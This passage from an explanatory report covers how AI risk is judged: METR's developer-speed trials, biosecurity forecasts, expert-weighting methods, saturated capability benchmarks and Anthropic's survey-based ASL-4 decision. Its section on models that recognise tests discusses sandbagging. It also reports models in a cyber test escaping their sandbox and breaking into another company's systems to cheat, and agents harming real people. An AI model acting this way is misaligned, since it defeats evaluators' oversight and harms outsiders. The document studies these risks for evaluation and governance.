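and adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and at the end of the study they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact it had increased their time by 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. A task that took 100 minutes without AI should have taken 76 minutes according to the forecasts and 80 according to the later estimates, but it took 119. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

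The developers got plenty of quick feedback on whether their code worked, but they could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI. An AI company's employee judging whether a model could replace a junior colleague must also compare what happened with a hypothetical case. METR gave little weight to Anthropic's staff survey, citing its own research on such surveys as one reason, but accepted the company's conclusion on other evidence.

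The study had a small sample of sixteen developers, who worked on projects that they knew unusually well and that had strict standards for new code. Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI slows programmers down in general, and the tools have improved greatly since. The 39-point gap between what the developers believed and what the researchers measured is more relevant here than the slowdown.

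METR's attempt to repeat the experiment went badly. The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

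The true saving was probably larger, because the study was missing the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, so they found it hard to say how long each had taken.

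METR called the new data an unreliable signal but still thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, partly because participants had told its researchers so. METR had earlier shown how badly developers judge their own speed, yet it now relied on their opinion because the measurement had failed. This was reasonable, since METR could explain why the missing tasks would make the time saving look too small. It also published the disappointing numbers, so readers could decide how much of the conclusion came from the data and how much from the conversations.

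The follow-up changes the answer about AI's effect on speed, but it doesn't show that developers have become better at estimating it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times faster. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. The researchers could look at public work by two of them, and were confident that both had exaggerated.

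METR still recommends surveys because they are cheap and can cover questions that are hard to study otherwise. It suggests asking managers about the value of their employees' work rather than asking employees how much faster AI makes them. That might help, but managers don't see what would have happened without AI either.

### Experts on biological risk

Experts on biological risk have made large errors in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most expected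 this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts may have been partly wrong about the present as well as the future. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, Google had released a model as early as February 2024 that beat the median virologist on the same test. That is easier than beating the best team, but it suggests that models were already much closer to that level than most of the experts realized.

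The error mattered because the experts had tied their estimates of risk to this test. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, but at 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team. A regulator who used only the first figure would soon have been relying on an estimate that the experts might have raised fivefold.

A second group of forecasters then made the opposite mistake about a more practical question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial with 153 novices mentioned in the first section. Half the participants had only the internet, and the rest also had leading AI models. They had eight weeks and very little guidance. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing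 a harmless virus. Five of the 76 with only the internet succeeded, and four of the 77 with AI.

Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results before knowing them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
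|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. Virologists knew the most about laboratory work but did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

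The forecasters were plainly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but the trial is weaker evidence that they were wrong about how much AI helps. Their median forecasts implied that AI would make success about 2.25 times as likely, and the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out a ratio as high as 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps. From all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though this estimate is also uncertain, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

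Between the second week and the eighth, the novices without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it was less useful. People who have only heard about a powerful model may therefore overrate it. That would be a problem for a common-knowledge test, since most of the public will never have tried the dangerous task with or without the model.

The first panel underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, and the second overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Because the errors ran in opposite directions, a regulator could not correct for both by adjusting forecasts the same way. The panels consisted of different experts answering different questions, so perhaps neither error is much of a guide to the next forecast. The members of the second panel also disagreed widely about the risk of a major outbreak in 2028.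 A quarter of them put it at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more, at least a two-hundredfold difference.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and their estimates under various possible results of a future trial moved much closer together. This convergence made the panel look more reliable, but some of it may have been people moving toward the group. The forecasters also predicted a success rate of only 7 percent if someone repeated the trial with AI models from 2026, barely above the 5.2 percent they had just learned about. The first panel's experience suggests that such cautious forecasts can quickly become outdated.

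### Giving more weight to experts with a good record

Parry and colleagues' survey was a simple form of structured judgement. Showing people the group's answers and asking them again is the core of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, does more to check how good the experts' judgement is.

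In Cooke's method, the organizer first asks the experts calibration questions, whose answers the organizer knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges her own uncertainty well, about 5 percent of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45 percent in each of the middle bins and 5 percent in the highest.

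The organizer then compares these expected shares, p, with the shares that actually occurred, s. For N questions, the expert's calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least as large as

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum is zero when the shares match perfectly, which gives a score of 1. As the shares diverge, the sum grows and the score falls toward 0. The expert also gets an information score, which is higher if her ranges are narrow, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges. Her weight is the product of the two scores, and an organizer can exclude experts whose calibration falls below a minimum.

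Suppose two experts answer ten calibration questions about what novices managed in earlier trials. One true answer falls in Anna's lowest bin, four in the next, five in the next and none in the highest. Her sum is about 1.5 and her calibration score is 0.68. Ben's counts are three, two, three and two, so half the true answers fall outside ranges that should have contained nine in ten. His sum is about 10.6 and his calibration score is 0.014. Ben gave much narrower ranges, so his information score is 2 and Anna's is 1. Multiplying each expert's calibration score by their information score gives 0.68 for Anna and 0.028 for Ben, so Anna gets 96 percent of the weight and Ben gets 4 percent.

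Now the organizer asks what share of novices would succeed at a dangerous task with a new model. Anna expects 10 percent and Ben expects 60 percent. A simple average would be 35 percent, but the weighted average is 12 percent. In a meeting, the group might well have accepted Ben's estimate because he was confident.

The best evidence that this works comes from Abigail Colson and Cooke's *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), which examined 33 studies that had used the method. They calculated the weights from most of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combinations scored better than simple averages in 26 of the 33 studies. That is fairly strong evidence, though Cooke was assessing his own method with his own scoring system. The test also used only calibration questions, because the answers to the questions organizers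 care about often never become known.

A panel that follows a structured procedure can still be wrong. The second group of biology forecasters gave numerical predictions under a fixed procedure, and their median for the novices with AI was still five times too high. But the error was clear once the results came in, and the researchers could score each forecaster. If the panel had said only that AI would be "a significant help" to novices, its members could have argued afterward that they had been right.

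An agency using Cooke's method for AI would have to choose its calibration questions carefully. It could ask experts to predict the results of tests and trials about to finish, which would give it a record of their accuracy within months. But questions about written tests are easier to supply than questions about laboratory work, and skill at predicting one may not carry over to the other. An expert who expected rapid progress in early 2025 would have predicted the virology test results well, but the same optimism about AI could have led her to overestimate how many novices would succeed in the laboratory that summer.

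## 2023 to 2026: dangerous-capability tests and why they lost force

The biology forecasters were trying to predict results on the kind of test that AI companies use to decide how to release a model. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to what its models could do, and other developers followed. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These policies rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, whose results were fairly clear at first because the models kept failing.

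### From a harm to a decision

An evaluator starts with a harm scenario, which names a kind of attacker and what the attacker wants to do. For example, a person with no laboratory training might want to make a known virus. The developer then sets a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of that model, lists two thresholds for biology and chemistry, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

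Nobody can safely act out the whole scenario, so the evaluator picks tasks the attacker would have to manage along the way, such as working out why an experiment failed. Virologists attempt the same tasks to provide a human baseline. The evaluator also tries to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation, which can mean giving the model tools, plenty of time and several attempts, and using a version with less training to refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise, the evaluator might mistake a refusal, or a failure caused by a badly worded question, for a lack of ability.

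The evaluator then compares the model's score with the baseline, and the company decides what to do. If the model did much worse than the virologists, it probably couldn't guide a novice, and ordinary safeguards are enough. If it matched them, the company might strengthen its safeguards or limit who can use the model. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical or security work must apply for Mythos.

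Cyber tests follow the same steps but can be much more realistic. The scenario might be a criminal group breaking into a company's network. The evaluator builds an imitation network, lets the model attack it, and compares the result with what a skilled professional could do in a given number of hours. The whole attack takes place on computers, so success is fairly direct evidence of ability, although a real company may have staff watching for intruders.

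One score can't describe the danger from every attacker. CSIS compares an attacker's skills, money, equipment and materials to rungs on a ladder, and recommends measuring how many rungs a model adds to those the attacker already has. A state laboratory may need only one more rung, while a novice may need many that no model can supply. Companies therefore usually run several kinds of test. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported probing by experts, two trials in which people used the model, and several automated evaluations.

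Most of the written tests were better at showing that a model was safe than that it was dangerous. Explaining why an experiment failed is easier than making a virus, so a model that can't explain the failure is unlikely to be much help in making the virus. This kind of argument is called a rule-out, because it concludes that a model is below the threshold from its failure at tasks that a model above the threshold would pass. But a model that passes may still be of little use to someone working in a lab.

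### How much a failed test proves

A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability when models with that ability rarely fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of every 1,000 new models have the ability, and that 10 percent of them fail the test, compared with 95 percent of the other 800. Then 20 models with the ability and 760 without it fail. A failed test therefore lowers the chance that a model has the ability from 20 percent to about 2.6 percent (20 of 780).

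In general, if p is the chance before the test, a is how often capable models fail and b is how often incapable models fail, the chance after a failed test is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The next table compares this working test with two faulty ones. In the second row, capable models fail half the time because they perform below their ability. In the third, nearly every model passes.

| | Capable models fail | Incapable models fail | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
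|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working test | 10% | 95% | 2.6% | 82% |
| Capable models underperform | 50% | 95% | 11.6% | 71% |
| Nearly every model passes | 1% | 5% | 4.8% | 20.7% |

If models underperform, a failed test leaves more than half of the original risk. If nearly every model passes the test, a failure would still be reassuring, but only 42 of the 1,000 models would fail. The evaluator would learn almost nothing new about the 958 that pass.

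The answer also depends on the starting chance of 20 percent, which somebody has to estimate. If it were 50 percent, a failure on the working test would still leave a 9.5 percent chance. Models improve with each generation, so the starting chance should rise, and a test that was good enough for last year's model may not be good enough for this year's.

### When every model passes

Until 2025, AI companies could point out that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Once models did better than experts on most of these benchmarks, companies could no longer use them to rule out the risk that a model would help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to an organizer of the novice laboratory trial in a post for METR (2026). Bengio and colleagues report that several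 developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

Other subjects have the same problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Newer benchmarks were only a little less likely to be saturated, with a rate of 42.9 percent among those less than two years old, compared with 54.5 percent among those more than five years old.

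Saturation can also make two models look alike when one is much more dangerous. Some commentators thought Mythos Preview was about as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that some of the scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic released to selected partners in April was much better at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. But many of the benchmarks in the comparison were close to their maximum score, so they could not show the difference.

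Evaluators can respond with harder tasks, at least until a model solves those too. In June 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities (METR 2026). Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not set a limit. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on seeing Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, but also on the trend among earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

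METR had even less test evidence for Mythos 5.2. In its November summary, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and outsiders can't repeat an interview the way they can rerun a test. METR has since published a fuller assessment of AI research at Anthropic, using much more internal information. By November, Anthropic had also rewritten its policy to rely less on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

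A high score on a saturated test can be awkward for a company too. When Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could run a simulated influence campaign, a version with reduced safety training scored in the range associated with the company's second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated. If weaker models would also have scored in that range, the result is poor evidence that Mythos 5.1 belongs above the threshold.

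Contamination has a similar effect but a different cause. If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can answer them from memory without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. If leaked questions let half of the incapable models in the invented example pass, a pass would raise the chance of danger from 20 percent to only 31 percent, instead of 82 percent.

Esposito and Zhang combine the two problems in one formula. In their model, each question adds to a benchmark's power to distinguish the strongest models by

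ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, φ is a curve that peaks when the two are equal, and ω is the question's weight. Exposure, z, runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that models or their developers know completely. A question of ideal difficulty loses half its value when z is 0.5 and all of it when z is 1. Esposito and Zhang think hard questions leak less often than easy ones, because specialists write them under controlled conditions and they circulate less widely.

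### Written answers and laboratory work

A new, secret and difficult benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. In one set of airline-booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the time, presumably because the correct response was often to leave the booking alone.

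The paper also argues that errors from different stages of a test multiply. If the tasks preserve 70 percent of what the evaluator wants to measure, the simulated users preserve 80 percent of that, and the scoring preserves 75 percent of what remains, the final score reflects at most 42 percent of the original target. These percentages are illustrative, and the paper presents the formula as a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, but it is a useful warning against checking only the scoring.

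For biological risk, the most important gap is between written work and laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did computer-based tasks with or without several leading models. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. They often did worse than the models alone.

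Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the trial in which novices worked in a real laboratory. As the previous section described, hardly any completed the three core tasks, and those with AI did no better than those without. Hong and colleagues gave the 153 participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so safeguards don't explain the result.

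How much AI helped seems to have depended on the task. In growing human cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner. The models had more trouble with assembling DNA, often giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. An expert might have noticed these errors, but a novice often can't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

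Some of the gap may come from how people used the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though they could have asked about photographs of failed experiments. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. All of them received only four hours of AI training, and a more practiced group might have done better.

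Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, with so few actual successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

The rule-out formula applies to trials as well as tests. Suppose we again start with a 20 percent chance, now that AI doubles the odds of success, and assume that a trial of a useless model gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the trial would miss a doubling 64 percent of the time, a negative result lowers the chance only to about 14 percent. For a tripling, the same result lowers it to about 7 percent. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but poor evidence against a moderate one.

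It was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants did not have to carry out the whole project. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions, while a patient attacker would have more time and perhaps better models.

Trials like this are slow. According to the organizer's post for METR, four people worked on it full-time for more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. A company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, between the post's estimates for two well-known biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). The post therefore blames a shortage of skilled organizers more than a lack of money.

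Companies use shorter exercises for their newest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of one in which participants had 16 hours and the help of Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants who worked on a problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

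The feasibility scores are probably the most useful of these results. The participants were guessing about something they had not tried, and METR's programmers were badly wrong when they made a similar guess about their own work. A report that would take experts three weeks to write is also not very dangerous if its plan wouldn't work. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was below its CB-2 threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know what number would have put it above. Without a cutoff fixed in advance, someone has to judge whether an improvement from 8.4 days to 15 is enough to cross the threshold.

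### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it may be under test. A model with this ability might behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from ordinary use and to exploit loopholes in tests, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

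Anthropic looks for this awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. An investigator examines transcripts with tools for reading a model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

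cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. This is a fair complaint, since a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, while one that treats the test as a game may look worse. The 43 percent also comes from audits of how the model behaves, and not from tests of what it can do. It doesn't follow that Mythos 5.2 hid any ability in its biology or cyber tests.

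The corresponding worry for capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails a test it could pass. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its assessment that models' covert capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes. The second row of the table shows how much sandbagging could matter, but nobody knows how often a capable model would fail on purpose.

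Giving the model more tests is not much of a remedy, because its failures may share a cause, as with the footbridge judges who used the same handbook. If a capable model's failures are independent accidents that happen 10 percent of the time, failing two tests lowers the chance of danger from 20 percent to about 0.3 percent. But if a capable model fails half the time because it often holds back, and it does so on every test or none, the first failure lowers the chance only to 11.6 percent and the second to 11.1 percent.

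Models can also score too high by cheating. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Their scores were no longer a good measure of whether they could do the assigned tasks, but the break-in was better evidence of dangerous cyber ability than any score would have been.

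That kind of accident makes realistic testing harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given agents internet access in a cyber test because real attackers have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people outside the task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October. These precautions seem necessary, but restricting internet access makes a test less like a real attack, and a model may more easily recognize it as a test.

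### What better tests could do

The tests still have value despite these faults. Even on the test that capable models fail half the time, a failing result lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to 11.6 percent, which is worth knowing if the test is cheap to run. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that benchmark scores are still useful evidence when readers take contamination, validity and testing conditions into account. *Measurement Without Validity* also rejects the idea that agent tests are worthless.

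Many of the repairs are fairly simple. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways they could mislead users and 196 ways to reduce the risk. One of these is to limit how often developers can run a benchmark, since unlimited attempts let them tune a model to it. Reporting uncertainty is another easy improvement, but Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

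All 26 benchmarks still had a significant weakness in at least one of the five areas that McGregor and colleagues scored. The scoring depends on expert opinion. When five reviewers separately checked one benchmark against the 196 repairs, they all agreed on 117, and their kappa was 0.53. The two judges in the first footbridge example did slightly better, at 0.58, but the reviewers could discuss their differences item by item and correct plain mistakes.

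Keeping the questions useful is harder and more expensive. Esposito and Zhang propose a secret pool of questions that evaluators keep renewing, with public rules for writing and scoring them. They expect the cost to rise steeply as models improve, because fewer people will be able to write questions that are hard for the best models. They also expect private companies to spend too little on this, since much of the benefit goes to others.

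Secret questions would make a finding harder to contest, because a company that disagreed with its result could not see the questions behind it. Having an independent examiner inspect the questions confidentially would solve part of this problem, but the company would have to trust the examiner.

The organizer of the laboratory trial suggests running a few models through such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker benchmarks that companies run on every model between trials. If a trial revealed a problem, the company could tighten its safeguards on a model it had already released. That works only if the company still controls the model, because a developer can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once people have downloaded them.

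These repairs are possible because capability tests have a real target, which researchers can approximate, slowly and at some expense, by watching novices do harmless versions of the work. When a written benchmark and a laboratory trial disagree, researchers at least know which is closer to that target. Racial scientists had no agreed target, so measuring skulls or skin more carefully would not have shown whether Blumenbach or Keane had drawn the boundaries correctly.

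Setting the threshold is still partly a value judgment, and Hong and colleagues point out that experts do not agree on how much help to a novice is meaningful. Suppose a perfect trial found that a model raised novices' success rate from 5 percent to 10 percent. One official could say the danger had doubled, and another could reply that nine out of ten novices still fail. Better tests would not settle that disagreement, but a government could settle it in advance by writing a number into the threshold.

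## 2025 to 2026: AI developers decide by judgement

AI developers wrote most of their early thresholds in words, so when the tests stopped giving clear answers, someone at the company had to decide whether a model had crossed one. At first, the companies assumed that it might have. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore added filters for dangerous requests and tightened security against theft of the model's weights.

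OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer to carry out tasks. The threshold for a High rating was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold, but it applied the High safeguards anyway. In February 2026 it took the same approach to cybersecurity with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

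In *Camille*, Judge Deady also had a default rule for doubtful cases, but it always went against the applicant. A developer that applies a precautionary rating bears much of the burden itself, along with the biologists whose harmless questions its filters block. That makes the rating easier to accept without proof.

Developers who take precautions still need to use judgement, because there is usually another threshold above the one in doubt. Anthropic still had to conclude that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4. It also had to decide that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, could go without the extra safeguards. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complained that Anthropic never explained how it had cleared Sonnet 4. The company kept pointing out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be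 dangerous.

He had the same complaint about OpenAI's o3, which matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of the High threshold and didn't say what result would have put o3 over it. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro after reporting results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

Stein-Perlman also thought that many of the scores were too low because the companies had tested their models badly. Meta, for example, reported a 5 percent success rate on a set of cyber tasks, but other researchers got 100 percent from the same model with better methods. He thought Meta's tests could not have shown that the model was safe, though he didn't think it was dangerous.

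### A survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic relied on judgement much more openly in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. The threshold was whether a model could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. A model that could do this might speed up AI development so much that the company could not make it safe in time.

Most of the automated tests for this ability were saturated. In one, the model had to speed up low-level code, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental supporting tools, more than twice its result with the standard tools. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic therefore based its determination mainly on a survey in which "0 of 16 participants" believed that the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three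 months.

The first answers were less uniform. Eleven of the sixteen thought a replacement unlikely even with three months of better tools, three thought it likely in that time, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic directly contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, such as that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

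Before the follow-up, two respondents picked at random would have agreed about 54 percent of the time on whether a replacement was likely (65 of the 120 possible pairs). Afterwards, everyone who had answered the question agreed. Anthropic had learned what the five meant, but nothing new about Opus 4.6. Clearing up a misunderstanding is a good reason to contact someone, but Anthropic selected people for follow-up because they had given the alarming answer, so if one or two of the other eleven had also misread the question, nobody would have found out.

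The respondents disagreed even more about their own productivity. Their estimates of how much the model raised it ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, called the decision "crazy" and thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, called the decision "objectively nuts" but had some sympathy for the company, because almost nobody was pressing it or its competitors to do better. Anthropic described a "gray zone" in which the ability was hard to rule out cleanly, and expected that near-future models could well cross the threshold.

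### METR's review

Anthropic repeated the survey result in its February 2026 Risk Report, as part of an argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR began reviewing the argument on March 6, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* contains METR's findings.

The reviewers found that "0 of 16" was wrong. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this person as a no because he or she "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote that an accurate summary would say that one participant gave no direct answer and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50 percent.

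A bigger problem was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who thought the chance was 1 percent had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent. METR rated this a significant weakness. It was also skeptical that staff could answer accurately, partly because of its own trial with programmers. It was especially skeptical when staff had to imagine what other people might get out of a model that the staff themselves had hardly used.

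The questionnaire's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic had titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told respondents at the top that it was a main input for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing, the small sample and the follow-up conversations minor issues. It saw only summaries of those conversations, and they did not suggest that anyone had strongly pressured the five.

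Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. The first was that an AI system that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results could speed up AI research enormously while people still chose the overall direction. Such a system could cause much the same danger as one that fully replaced researchers. The second was that Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences without arguing for that view, which METR thought was probably right.

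METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6, on examples of the model's mistakes and other information that Anthropic had shared privately, and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic published.

The months of public use are decent evidence, since many users had the skill and motive to automate their own research. But this evidence didn't exist until after the release, so Anthropic could not have used it in February. A reviewer who confirms a judgement this way has shown that the company was right about Opus 4.6, but has not shown that its method would catch a model that had crossed the threshold.

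Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review and a right to redact sensitive material, but used neither. It also let METR say publicly that the review was under way the whole time, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements in March and a draft in April. It then published two versions of the review, one assessing the Risk Report as it stood and one allowing for corrections expected from Anthropic, with an appendix listing the changes between them. This is good practice because readers can see which criticisms the company had answered.

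### What no yeses out of sixteen can show

Suppose that the sixteen were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff and that none of them answered yes. If a share p of all the staff would answer yes, the chance of getting no yeses from sixteen people is

(1 − p)¹⁶

If 17 percent of the staff believed that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of sixteen respondents would say so. The survey is therefore compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a share as high as 17 percent. If only fifteen of the answers were real, the limit would be 18 percent. If the first answers were the sincere ones, five yeses out of sixteen would imply a share between 11 and 59 percent.

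A larger survey would narrow these limits. With no yeses among 1,600 people, the upper bound would be about 0.2 percent. But p is the share of staff who would answer yes, not the probability that the model is dangerous. If everyone at one company put the chance of danger at 2 percent and everyone at another put it at 45 percent, both companies would report no yeses, however many people they asked.

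In February, Mowshowitz objected that an employee who gives a 10 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold has not ruled it out. The survey was supposed to rule it out. He also wondered how many yes answers would have changed the decision. The policy analyst Dean Ball wanted to know more about the experimental tools behind the 427-fold speedup, and Mowshowitz hoped that everyone surveyed had known about them. If only one or two of the sixteen respondents had, their answers should have counted for more than the rest.

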